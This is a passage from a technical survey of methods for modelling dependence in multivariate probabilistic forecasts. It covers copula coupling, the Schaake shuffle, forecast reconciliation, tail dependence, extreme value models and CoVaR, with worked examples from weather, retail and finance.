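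Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, restore the dependence between separately corrected forecasts by copying the rank order of the raw ensemble runs. Suppose a four-member ensemble gives, after correction, equally likely temperatures of 13, 16, 18 and 21 °C for Berlin and 11, 12, 14 and 17 °C for Hamburg.

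| Member | Raw Berlin (rank) | Raw Hamburg (rank) | New Berlin | New Hamburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 (2) | 11 (2) | 16 | 12 |
| B | 17 (4) | 13 (3) | 21 | 14 |
| C | 15 (3) | 14 (4) | 18 | 17 |
| D | 12 (1) | 10 (1) | 13 | 11 |

Member B was the warmest for Berlin and the second warmest for Hamburg, so it receives Berlin's highest corrected value and Hamburg's second highest. Each city keeps its four corrected temperatures, but they are reassigned among the members. Leaving both lists in ascending order would have made the two cities' temperatures always rise together, while shuffling them at random would have treated the cities as independent.

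The Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004, does the same with past observations in place of ensemble members. If the four template dates had Berlin temperatures of 9, 20, 16 and 13 °C and Hamburg temperatures of 12, 18, 13 and 10 °C, the scenarios would be 13 °C in Berlin with 12 °C in Hamburg, 21 with 17, 18 with 14, and 16 with 11. For forecasts covering several days, each template is a run of consecutive days, so the scenarios also take their dependence over time from the past observations.

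The Schaake shuffle assumes that places varied together on the chosen dates as they will on the forecast day. Schefzik and colleagues call it a major limitation that the standard version picks dates without regard to current weather, and *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) instead selects dates with similar conditions. Ensemble copula coupling takes its dependence from today's runs, so it can respond to today's weather. It assumes that the members are interchangeable and that the weather model gets the dependence right. Schefzik and colleagues think the second assumption is plausible because the model solves the equations of the atmosphere, but they advise checking it against observations. A shop or a bank usually has no such model, so it has to take the dependence from past dates.

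Reordering takes little computation even for very large forecasts. Five weather variables on a 500 × 500 grid with ten vertical levels and 72 forecast times make 900 million outcomes. A general Gaussian copula for them would need about $4\times10^{17}$ correlations, whereas ensemble copula coupling needs only the ranks. But a template of 50 members yields only 50 scenarios, which is too few to estimate a 99% quantile. Reusing the template to draw more scenarios adds no new combinations of ranks.

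According to *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022), comparisons have often found that the two methods perform about equally well. In *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, Lakatos (2026) reports that no approach has been best across weather variables and prediction systems. Lakatos proposes searching for a good template. The search starts from the ranks of 50 past observations, swaps two ranks at one station, and keeps the swap if it lowers a weighted average of the energy and variogram scores on past forecasts. For wind speed at 129 German stations and temperature at 69, the new templates lowered the energy score by 1.1% to 2.0% and the variogram score by 5.4% to 8.0%, compared with the strongest existing methods. Lakatos tested the templates on later dates than those used in the search, but with the same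 scores, which favours a method that optimises them. When Lakatos added calibration terms to the search, the covariances improved, but some of the gains in the other scores shrank.

### Adding copulas to quantile models

*Deep Generative Quantile-Copula Models for Probabilistic Forecasting* (Wen and Torkkola, 2019) applies the idea to neural networks that forecast demand at Amazon. The network takes a quantile level as an input and returns the matching quantile of a product's sales in each of the next 52 weeks. A second part of the network outputs a correlation matrix for a Gaussian copula over those weeks. Wen and Torkkola train the quantiles first with pinball loss, then convert past sales to quantile levels and fit the copula by maximum likelihood. Since the matrix depends on the product's history and features, the dependence between weeks can differ between products and change over time.

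Wen and Torkkola tested the model on 180,000 products by forecasting total sales from the first week up to a later week. The benchmark was a network trained directly on a selection of such totals. At level 0.95, the model's pinball loss was 83% higher than the benchmark's without the copula and 3% higher with it. At level 0.1, it was 65% higher without the copula and 1% higher with it. At the median, the loss was 0.98 times the benchmark's with or without the copula. Dependence changes the spread of a total much more than its centre, so a test on medians alone would not have shown the copula's benefit. Each total covered only one product, and Wen and Torkkola describe how to extend the model across products but do not test the extension.

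In *Static and Dynamic Models for Multivariate Distribution Forecasts*, Alexander, Han and Meng (2021) propose factor quantile models for financial returns. They regress each series on common factors at nine quantile levels from 0.001 to 0.999, join the nine quantiles with a smooth curve that preserves their order, and add a Gaussian copula. The factors are principal components of the same day's returns, so their values are unknown the day before. The better version therefore uses only the components that vary least and sets them to their mean of zero, which makes the regression intercepts the forecast quantiles. This static model reacts to a change in volatility only as new days enter the estimation window.

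One study compared a factor model with multivariate GARCH models, which combine a volatility equation for each series with a matrix of correlations that is either constant or varies over time. It used daily forecasts from 2007 to 2018 for three groups of series: eight exchange rates, eight US interest rates and eight commodity indices. Each group was evaluated with the energy score and three variogram scores, giving 12 comparisons. The factor model fitted to 250 days was statistically indistinguishable from the best model in seven of them, GARCH with varying correlations in six, and GARCH with constant correlations in two. Rankings depended on the score. For interest rates, GARCH with varying correlations did best on two of the variogram scores, while GARCH with constant correlations did best on the energy score. The factor models were more than five times as fast to fit as GARCH with varying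 correlations.

Alexander and colleagues conclude that factor models match or exceed the accuracy of standard GARCH models, but part of the result probably reflects failures in estimating the GARCH models. They report that the GARCH parameters sometimes did not converge and that they then substituted earlier values. Both GARCH models use the same kind of volatility equation, yet the average CRPS for the pound was 22% higher with constant correlations. For the one-year interest rate, both had nearly twice the CRPS of the simpler models. The comparison is useful in practice because a bank that fits the models without supervision would face these failures too, but it is weaker evidence that static models describe returns better.

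The same copula can also join the quantile autoregressions of Koenker and Xiao, in which a uniform random level $U_t$ determines each day's value. Castillo-Mateo, Gelfand and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian joint quantile autoregression*, give each series its own equation, with quantiles that cannot cross, and link the levels through a Gaussian copula. They estimate the equations and the copula together, which also measures the uncertainty in the correlation. For daily maximum and minimum temperatures in Zaragoza over 153 summer days, the correlation was 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.45. At 0.32, both series exceed their 95% quantiles on about 0.76% of days, three times as often as under independence. Separate models would do for Pamplona, where the correlation was only 0.06 and its interval included zero, perhaps because a fresh north-westerly wind often blows there at night.

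In a spatial version for 18 sites, the correlation falls with distance. Castillo-Mateo and colleagues call this version illustrative and warn that a Gaussian copula may be unsuitable because it implies that the most extreme outcomes at different sites are nearly independent. Fitting is also slow, because each estimation step requires solving an equation for the quantile level of every past outcome.

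### Dependence over time in foundation models

Building sample paths by feeding a foundation model's draws back into it is slow, since a hundred paths of 14 days can take 1,400 runs. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, run the model once for all 14 days and join the daily forecasts with a Gaussian copula. The correlation between days $h$ and $h'$ is $\rho^{|h-h'|}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive values in the series' history.

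The experiments tested this method with three models on business, economic and tourism series, drawing ten paths for each series. On the daily data from the M4 forecasting competition, the method was 3.7 times as fast as repeated runs for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times as fast for TiRex and 100 times as fast for TimesFM. Variogram scores were generally similar or better. CRPS also improved in many cases, most clearly at long horizons.

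The copula cannot have improved CRPS, because it leaves the marginal forecasts unchanged. The gain comes from using the model's direct forecast for day 14 instead of one built on 13 simulated days. Baron and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding the errors that compound when the model takes its own output as input. In one of their examples, a series rises along a nearly straight line, but some paths from repeated runs leave the trend or start growing exponentially.

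Estimating $\rho$ from the raw series again uses the correlation between outcomes instead of the correlation between forecast errors. In a random walk, forecast errors accumulate, so the errors for days 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.71 and those for days 1 and 14 only 0.27. The series' autocorrelation, however, is close to one. With $\rho=0.99$, the copula would use correlations of 0.99 and 0.88 for these pairs, and the simulated paths would run almost parallel. This overstates the spread of the 14-day total by at most 15%, a much smaller error than the one from treating the days as independent.

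### A test with identical marginal forecasts

*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of dependence in 14 forecasting tasks from fev-bench. Each task has 3 to 28 series and 8 to 168 time steps. Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 supply the quantiles without retraining.

For 100 paths, the researchers take 100 values from each marginal forecast, at levels 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. Every method receives exactly these values and decides only which path gets which value. They compare independent assignment with Gaussian copulas that link time steps, series or both, and with a version of the Schaake shuffle that uses past stretches of the data. The copulas' correlations come from ranks in each task's history. The table gives the average improvement over independent assignment at 100 paths:

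| Dependence added | Variogram score over time | Variogram score across series | Energy score | CRPS of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 21.6% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 24.6% |
| Across series | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Both | 21.6% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 26.1% |
| Schaake shuffle | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 21.3% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a copula that links only time steps leaves different series independent at the same step. Results were similar with 10 and 50 paths, and when each method drew its own values. When the copula linked both time steps and series, the score over time improved on all 14 tasks, but the score across series improved on only 11. On quarterly US economic data, the score over time improved by 62%, while the score across series got 3.9% worse.

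Linking the series alone barely changed the energy score, but the change was consistent enough to detect. At 10 paths, where the average improvement was also 0.02%, the 95% interval for the difference in raw scores excluded zero. As in the earlier comparison of the two scores, a small percentage change doesn't mean the dependence is unimportant.

The study's closest measure of accuracy for a total is the CRPS of the average over all series and time steps. It improved by 10.3% with links over time and by 6.6% with both kinds of link. The second figure is lower largely because of one task, daily air quality, which had only three forecasts per model. On that task, the score with both kinds of link was 98% worse than under independence. On the other 13 tasks, the average improvement with both kinds was 14.6%.

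Setting $\rho$ to 0.9 for every task captured dependence over time nearly as well as estimating it from history. It improved the score over time by 20.3%, compared with 21.5% for the estimated values, a difference within sampling error. Setting $\rho$ to 0.99 improved it by only 14.6%. The exact correlations mattered more across series. Replacing each task's correlations with their average, or assigning them to the wrong pairs, worsened the score across series on 12 of 14 tasks.

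The study also shows that sharing information between series doesn't replace a copula. Linking Chronos-2's forecasts over time and across series improved the score across series by 2.8% with group attention off and by 3.2% with it on.

Choi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks and models they tested, and do not claim to have found the true copula or improved any decision. Past dependence may not last, and correlations of past ranks only approximate the dependence that remains after the model's forecast. Their copula uses the same dependence between series at every horizon, cannot represent one series leading another, and misses asymmetric or unusually strong dependence in the tails. The Schaake shuffle needs enough relevant history. Tail forecasts are further limited because the models supplied only levels 0.1 to 0.9, and a fixed rule produced everything beyond them.

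### When the parts and the total disagree

The warehouse manager may already have a forecast of total demand from a model fitted to past totals. Suppose its 0.9 quantile is 130 crates, while the shops' 0.9 quantiles add up to 90 + 53 = 143. Both numbers can be right, because a quantile of a sum need not equal the sum of the quantiles. The mismatch therefore doesn't make the forecasts incoherent. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (2023) defines forecasts as coherent if the forecast distribution of every total equals the distribution of the sum of its parts.

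Models fitted separately usually fail this test because each makes its own errors. No joint distribution could produce some of the resulting combinations of forecasts. In Wen and Torkkola's experiment, the benchmark networks separately forecast total sales over many different periods. In 7% to 9% of cases, a quantile for a longer period was lower than the same quantile for a shorter period within it, which is impossible because sales cannot be negative.

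The simplest way to get coherent forecasts is to simulate the shops jointly and add up each scenario. This discards the separate forecast of the total, which may be the most accurate of the three because some of the shops' random variation cancels. Reconciliation uses all three forecasts. *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (2018) describes drawing a joint sample of the parts and the total, then multiplying each sampled vector by a projection matrix to move it to a nearby vector whose parts sum to the total.

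Suppose one draw has North at 70 crates, South at 40 and the total at 104. The parts exceed the total by 6. The smallest adjustment, measured by the sum of squared changes, takes 2 from each shop and adds 2 to the total, giving 68, 38 and 106. If the forecasts differ in reliability, the adjustment can take that into account:

$$\tilde y=\hat y-Wc\,(c^\top Wc)^{-1}c^\top\hat y,\qquad c=(1,\,1,\,-1)^\top .$$

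Here $\hat y$ holds the draws for North, South and the total, $c^\top\hat y$ is the gap of 6, and $W$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 for North and 1 each for South and the total, North falls by 4 crates, South falls by 1 and the total rises by 1. The adjusted draws are 66, 39 and 105. North changes most because its forecast is the least reliable.

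*Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) extends a proof that adjusting every draw in this way produces a sample from the reconciled distribution. It generates the draws with a joint bootstrap based on the past errors of all the series. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) applies the same approach when daily forecasts must also add up to weekly ones, and notes that one can choose how to generate draws separately from how to reconcile them. The R package in *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026) adjusts each draw independently, using least squares by default.

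Another approach is to reconcile the quantiles directly. *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021) keeps the median forecasts consistent and uses them to reconcile the other quantile levels. It describes a consistency penalty at every quantile level as the straightforward extension. If that penalty pushes the 0.9 quantile of the total towards the sum of the shops' 0.9 quantiles, it favours the value that would be correct if the two shops always rose and fell together.

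Reconciliation makes draws add up but doesn't correct their dependence. Suppose demand at each of two shops is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.6, so the total has a standard deviation of 1.79. All three marginal forecasts are correct, but the forecaster draws from them independently and reconciles by least squares. The reconciled total is two thirds of its own draw plus one third of the sum of the shops' draws, and its standard deviation is only 1.28. Every scenario now adds up, but the forecast of the total, which was correct before reconciliation, is 28% too narrow. With the right dependence, the three draws would have added up without reconciliation.

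## Modelling whether extremes occur together

A bank that joins its loss forecasts with a Gaussian copula also makes an assumption, perhaps without meaning to, about how often extreme losses occur together. Another copula with the same correlation can make joint losses beyond the 99.9% quantile almost five times as frequent. The two copulas look much the same on ordinary days, so the bank has few observations to help it choose between them.

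### Two coefficients, one for each tail

Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the quantile levels at which two series land. The upper and lower tail dependence coefficients are

$$\lambda_U=\lim_{u\to1}P(U_2>u\mid U_1>u)=\lim_{u\to1}\frac{1-2u+C(u,u)}{1-u},\qquad \lambda_L=\lim_{u\to0}\frac{C(u,u)}{u}.$$

If a tail-dependence coefficient is zero, the series are asymptotically independent in that tail. *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient* (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005) points out that both coefficients depend only on the copula. Heavier-tailed marginals make each series' extremes larger but no more likely to coincide across series.

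Correlation doesn't determine these coefficients. For a Gaussian copula both are zero at any correlation below one. For a Student-t copula with correlation $\rho$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives

$$\lambda_U=\lambda_L=2\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $T_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of a Student t with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\nu=4$, the square root is $\sqrt{5\times0.5/1.5}=1.29$. A Student t with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 with probability 0.127, so the coefficient is 0.25. Raising $\nu$ to 10 lowers it to 0.08. It is also 0.08 with 4 degrees of freedom and no correlation at all.

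The method for simulating the t copula explains that last result. The forecaster draws two normal numbers and divides both by the same random factor. When that factor is small, both numbers become large, whether or not they were correlated.

Forecasts are made at finite levels, and there the contrast is less stark. This is the probability that one series exceeds its quantile given that the other does, with correlation 0.5:

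| Level | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Extremes can therefore be dependent under the Gaussian copula even though its tail-dependence coefficient is zero, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* also stresses. At the 99% level, joint exceedances are still 13 times as frequent as under independence. Someone who needs only the 95% quantile of a total may lose little by using the Gaussian copula. At 99.9% the choice of copula matters a great deal, and data from outside the tails offer limited help in making it, because the two copulas are similar in the centre, as *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) notes.

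### Copulas with unequal tails

Gaussian and t copulas model joint crashes and joint booms symmetrically. Frahm and colleagues advise caution in assuming this symmetry for asset returns, because investors react differently to good and bad news. Archimedean copulas can model the two tails differently. They have the form $C(u,v)=\phi^{-1}(\phi(u)+\phi(v))$, where the generator $\phi$ is a decreasing function that usually has one parameter. Yéo, Nadarajah and Sawadogo (2026), in *Explicit Expressions for Multidimensional Value-at-Risk under Archimedean Copulas*, classify the common families by tail dependence. The Clayton copula has lower tail dependence, the Gumbel and Joe copulas have upper tail dependence, and the Frank and Ali–Mikhail–Haq copulas have neither.

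One can compare copula families by giving them all the same Kendall's tau, a correlation based on ranks. A tau of one third corresponds to a correlation parameter of 0.5 in the Gaussian and t copulas.

| Copula | Upper coefficient | Given one above its 99% quantile, chance that the other is | Lower coefficient | Given one below its 1% quantile, chance that the other is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
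| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Clayton | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gumbel | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Frank | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

So the same rank correlation is compatible with joint 1% losses on anything from 3% to 50% of one series' bad days. (For the last two columns, read the series as returns, so that the lower tail holds the losses.)

Theory also supports using the Clayton copula for the lower tail alone. Frahm and colleagues cite a proof by Juri and Wüthrich that any Archimedean copula whose generator meets a certain condition is close to a Clayton copula when both series are below a low enough threshold. A forecaster can therefore fit a Clayton copula only to the observations where both series are below the threshold and use a different model for the rest.

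### Ten series instead of two

A one-parameter Archimedean copula for ten series gives all 45 pairs the same dependence, which is rarely plausible. The t copula lets each pair have its own correlation but uses one degrees-of-freedom parameter $\nu$ for all pairs. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil (2005) extended it to grouped and skewed t copulas, which allow more varied dependence.

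Vine copulas go further by building the joint distribution from pairs. Kraus and Czado (2016), in *D-vine copula based quantile regression*, use a type called a D-vine, which puts the series in a row. For three series the density is

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_1f_2f_3\;\cdot\;c_{12}\,c_{23}\;\cdot\;c_{13;2}.$$

The first three factors are the marginal densities. The copula densities $c_{12}$ and $c_{23}$ join neighbouring series. The last factor joins series 1 and 3 after accounting for series 2, so its inputs are the quantile levels of $x_1$ and $x_3$ in their distributions given $x_2$. If all three series are jointly normal with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the last copula is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.33, because series 2 accounts for part of the link. Five series need ten copulas, of which four join neighbours, three join pairs given one other series, two join pairs given two others, and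 one joins a pair given three others. Ten series need 45.

Each of the 45 pair copulas can come from a different family. One pair might crash together, another boom together and a third have no tail dependence. But the forecaster has to choose the type of tail dependence for every pair, often from a handful of joint extremes. The order of the row also matters, and ten series have 1.8 million distinct orders. To predict one series from the others, Kraus and Czado add predictors one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit. Like most users of vines, they also assume that the copula of series 1 and 3 given series 2 is the same whatever value series 2 takes. This assumption could fail when series 2 is in a crisis.

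### Dependence that changes over time

Suppose two series have a Gaussian copula every day, but the correlation is 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the others. Over all days, the probability that one exceeds its 99% quantile given that the other does is 0.28, and at 99.9% it is 0.22. A t copula with a constant correlation of 0.5 gives 0.29 and 0.26. The two models are hard to distinguish by counting joint extremes, even over a long period, but they lead to different forecasts. Under the first model, if the forecaster knows which kind of day is coming, the probability at the 99% quantile is 0.54 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.02 when it is 0.1.

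Refitting the copula on a moving window is the simplest way to let dependence change over time. Bianchi, De Luca and Rivieccio (2020), in *CoVaR with volatility clustering, heavy tails and non-linear dependence*, paired each of twelve euro-area banks with the Euro Stoxx 50 index and refitted each pair's copula on the previous five years of data for each of 3,389 days. Each time, they chose among the normal copula, the t copula and two asymmetric Archimedean copulas, using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises the number of parameters. They chose the t copula in about 88% of the 40,668 fits, the asymmetric BB1 copula in about 12% and the normal copula in 0.5%.

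This is good evidence against a constant normal copula, but not proof of tail dependence. Correlation can change within five years, which would also favour the t copula. A multivariate GARCH model with varying correlations accounts for such changes directly, but its estimate of correlation on any given day is noisier.

### Extreme value models and their main weakness

Multivariate extreme value theory tries to do for dependence what the generalised Pareto distribution does for the tail of a single series. It starts from the largest value of each series over many periods and asks which copulas can describe these maxima in the limit. The answer is the max-stable copulas, which satisfy

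$$C(u^{1/m},v^{1/m})^m=C(u,v)\quad\text{for every } m>0 .$$

The Gumbel and Hüsler–Reiss copulas are both extreme-value copulas. The Hüsler–Reiss copula has upper tail dependence coefficient $\lambda_U=2-2\Phi(a/2)$ for a parameter $a$. All extreme-value copulas reduce to $C(u,u)=u^{2-\lambda_U}$ on the diagonal, so the conditional exceedance probability barely changes between the 95% and 99.9% levels. The forecaster can therefore extrapolate easily by estimating $\lambda_U$ where data exist and using it at more extreme quantiles.

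Extrapolating with a max-stable copula can overstate the chance that extremes occur together. Suppose two jointly normal series have correlation 0.5, and a max-stable copula is chosen to match their joint exceedances at the 95% quantile. At the 99.9% quantile, the copula implies a 0.21 probability that one series exceeds its quantile given that the other does, but the true probability is 0.05. The error arises because the series are dependent at every observable level but independent in the limit, which a max-stable copula cannot represent.

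Heffernan and Tawn (2004), in *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values*, proposed a model that covers both cases. They first transform every series to a common scale, on which a high value $y$ has exceedance probability of about $e^{-y}$. When series $i$ is above a high threshold, they model each other series $j$, if positively associated with it, as

$$Y_j=a\,Y_i+Y_i^{\,b}\,Z .$$

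If $a=1$ and $b=0$, series $j$ rises as fast as series $i$ and the two are dependent in the limit. With a smaller $a$, the gap between them widens as $i$ becomes more extreme. The forecaster estimates $a$ and $b$ by regression and keeps the past residuals $Z$. To simulate, the forecaster draws $Y_i$ above the threshold, picks a past residual at random, computes $Y_j$ and converts both back to their original units. Taking the residuals of all the other series from the same day preserves the dependence among those series, and the method works with any number of series.

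Heffernan and Tawn applied their method to five air pollutants measured in Leeds from 1994 to 1998. They used plots of the winter data to compare nitrogen oxide with each of the other four, and dependence in the limit looked feasible only with nitrogen dioxide and particulates. A max-stable model would have either imposed that dependence on the other two pairs or treated them as independent.

For jointly normal series, the theory gives $a=\rho^2$ and $b=1/2$, but only in a limit that real data approach very slowly. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 and one series is exactly at its 99.9% quantile, the other has a 3.7% probability of exceeding its own 99.9% quantile, but the limiting formula gives 0.06%. Heffernan and Tawn therefore estimate $a$ and $b$ from the data and require only that the fit be stable over the range of levels in use.

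The model also does not ensure that the equation for $j$ given $i$ is consistent with the one for $i$ given $j$. *Extremal characteristics of conditional models* later proved that the model does not capture how fast joint extremes become rarer when the series are independent in the limit. The model is therefore safer for moderate extrapolation than for once-in-a-millennium events.

### A CoVaR estimate built from the tails

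CoVaR is the quantile of the system's loss given that a bank is in distress. *An Extreme Value Approach to CoVaR Estimation* (Nolde, Zhou and Zhou, 2022) expresses it as a more extreme, unconditional quantile of the same loss. The paper's application defines distress as the bank's worst 2% of days and uses a CoVaR level of 95%.

The forecaster first standardises each series' losses with a GARCH model, as in McNeil and Frey's method for VaR. The forecaster then estimates the tail index $\gamma$ of the system's standardised losses with the Hill estimator, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of each of the $k$ largest losses to the $(k+1)$th largest. For the S&P 500, with $k=200$, the estimate was 0.257.

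The second ingredient is the tail dependence function,

$$R(x,y)=\lim_{u\to0}\frac{P(\text{bank in its worst share }ux,\ \text{system in its worst share }uy)}{u},$$

of which $R(1,1)$ is the upper tail dependence coefficient. Counting days on which both losses rank near the top gives a rough estimate. Nolde and colleagues then choose the member of a parametric family that best matches certain averages of it. One such family, the logistic, has the tail of the Gumbel copula:

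$$R(x,y)=x+y-\big(x^{1/\theta}+y^{1/\theta}\big)^{\theta}.$$

Suppose the fit gives $\theta=0.6$, and so a coefficient of 0.48. The probability that distress coincides with a system loss beyond CoVaR is $0.02\times0.05=0.001$. Let $s$ be the share of all days on which the system's loss exceeds CoVaR. The definition of $R$ then gives $0.02\,R(1,s/0.02)=0.001$, or $R(1,s/0.02)=0.05$. Solving this gives $s/0.02=0.0547$, so $s$ is 0.0011 and CoVaR is the system's unconditional 99.89% quantile.

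The tail index takes the forecaster from a quantile with plenty of data to this one:

$$\mathrm{CoVaR}=\mathrm{VaR}_{95\%}\times\Big(\frac{0.05}{s}\Big)^{\gamma}=1.8\times45.7^{0.25}=4.7 ,$$

taking 1.8 standard deviations as the system's 95% VaR and 0.25 as the tail index. If tomorrow's forecast standard deviation is 1.2% and the mean is zero, the CoVaR is 5.6%. Under independence it would be only 2.2%.

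Errors in the marginal tail can matter more than errors in dependence. In this example, a tail index of 0.30 instead of 0.25 raises CoVaR from 4.7 to 5.7 standard deviations, whereas assuming perfect dependence raises it only to 4.8. Nolde and colleagues found the same in simulations with logistic dependence. The true CoVaR was 367, but their estimates averaged 446 with a standard deviation of 128. Supplying the true tail index cut the standard deviation to 29.

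They tested the method on 14 US financial institutions, with the S&P 500 as the system, over 5,535 days from 2000 to 2021. If the forecasts were correct, the expected number of days in the sample on which a given institution exceeds its VaR and the index exceeds its CoVaR would be between five and six. Estimates based on the t and asymmetric logistic families passed the coverage test for all 14 institutions, while those based on the Hüsler–Reiss family failed for five. Passing is weak evidence, however, because the test relies on so few expected events.

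Out of sample, the new method had a lower average pinball loss than both a fully parametric model and an earlier extreme value method for 10 of the 14 institutions. However, it was tested in five versions and each rival in only one. The asymmetric logistic version alone beat both rivals for 7 of the 14. That version came out ahead when Nolde and colleagues pooled the scores across institutions, which is better evidence for it than the count of institutions.

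The method also requires tail dependence to exist. Estimated coefficients ranged from 0.16 for Humana to 0.45 for JPMorgan, with standard errors near 0.02. Those errors measure sampling variation, not the risk that the extrapolation to the limit is wrong. Nolde and colleagues also chose the institutions partly for their compliance with the model's assumptions. They say they filtered each series separately because removing changes in correlation first would have weakened the tail dependence. Part of the tail dependence they measured may therefore come from changing correlation, as in the earlier example.

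### Separating marginals from dependence in a diffusion model

Diffusion models are neural networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. Applied to several series, they can learn the marginals and the dependence at the same time. In *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas*, Huk, Wang and Bresar (2026) argue that models trained end to end in this way have a "normality bias", meaning that they fit typical days well but understate tail risk.

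An alternative method trains the marginal distributions and the copula separately. For each series, a network takes the last 14 returns and outputs a mixture of nine distributions, three of them Student t, so the marginals can have heavy tails. The method then converts past returns to quantile levels, and those to normal scores. The copula model gradually adds noise that destroys the dependence between the scores while keeping each one standard normal. A classifier learns to distinguish the original scores from the fully noised ones. The odds it gives that a point is original equal the copula density at that point, so the method doesn't require choosing a copula family. Reversing the noising process produces new samples.

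Huk and colleagues compared it with two end-to-end diffusion models, CSDI and TMDM, using data on nine cryptocurrencies at ten-minute intervals from the first three quarters of 2022.

| | Diffusion copula | CSDI | TMDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all times | 0.00176 | 0.00164 | 0.00166 |
| CRPS when more than two assets are in their 5% tails | 0.00322 | 0.00361 | 0.00372 |
| Share of returns above 0.5% that the forecast also put above 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

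The new model was 6% to 7% worse overall but 11% to 13% better during joint extremes. In calibration plots, outcomes landed in the far tails of both rivals' forecasts more often than the forecasts implied, which supports the finding about marginals.

The figures for joint extremes are weaker evidence. The second row selects times by their outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. CRPS also ignores dependence, so it cannot show that the copula helped. Of the competing models, TMDM missed the stronger co-movement in the tails, while CSDI overestimated correlation there. A t copula with the same marginals would have been a more informative comparison, because it would show whether the gain comes from the diffusion copula or just from modelling the marginals separately. The diffusion model assumes that the copula does not depend on recent history, so it cannot predict a rise in dependence.

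### Can a short record choose a tail copula?

Some backtests support the use of tail copulas. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the multivariate normal model gave acceptable VaR forecasts at the 5% tail level but failed every CoVaR test, while the three non-normal alternatives did well. The normal model also had normal marginals, so its copula may not be the only reason it failed. Huk and colleagues repeat the common criticism that the critical flaw in banks' pre-2008 models was assuming independence in the limit. Any bank that runs simulations must use some copula, so it makes an assumption about joint extremes even if it doesn't choose one deliberately.

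The argument against modelling whether extremes occur together is that there is too little data at the levels that matter. Bianchi and colleagues could not test CoVaR with both tails at 1%, because they would expect fewer than one exceedance in 3,389 forecasts. Frahm and colleagues explain that when extremes are scarce, estimates are sensitive to the method. A parametric copula is efficient if correctly specified but biased otherwise. A nonparametric estimate avoids that bias but has a larger variance. Lowering the threshold adds days to the sample, but they are less like the extremes of interest.

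The choice of copula strongly affects how often two series are expected to be extreme together. In a century of trading, about 25,000 days, two series with a Kendall's tau of one third would both exceed their 99.9% quantiles on an average of 1.4 days under a Gaussian copula, 6.6 under a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom and 10 under a Gumbel copula. With no assumption about dependence, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 25. Holding enough capital for the worst case is safe but expensive. For two standard normal losses, the 99% quantile of the total can be as high as 5.15, compared with 4.03 under a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.5, so a bank would need 28% more capital.

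As a middle course, the forecaster can run a stress scenario, either setting the correlation to its highest level in a past crisis or assuming that both series exceed their 99% quantiles, and report the resulting loss without claiming to know its probability. This seems more honest than fitting a copula at the 99.9% level and beyond. At 95%, and at 99% with a couple of decades of data, fitting a copula is defensible because it can be checked against the number of joint exceedances.

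The most useful check is a plot of the conditional exceedance probability against the quantile level, with confidence intervals. *Tail dependence coefficients*, from the documentation of the statistics library OpenTURNS, illustrates it with samples from a Frank and a Gumbel copula. The forecaster compares the observed curve with the same curve for the fitted copula. A t copula overstates joint extremes if the observed curve keeps falling towards zero, and a Gaussian copula understates them if the observed curve levels off. Ranking each series within the sample keeps errors in the marginal forecasts out of the comparison.

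Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the true copula is a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom. The forecaster wants an 80% chance of rejecting the Gaussian copula in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Level | Joint exceedances per 1,000 days, Gaussian | Same, t copula | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12.2 | 16.9 | about 4,000 (16 years) |
| 99% | 1.3 | 2.9 | about 5,000 (20 years) |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.26 | about 20,000 (80 years) |

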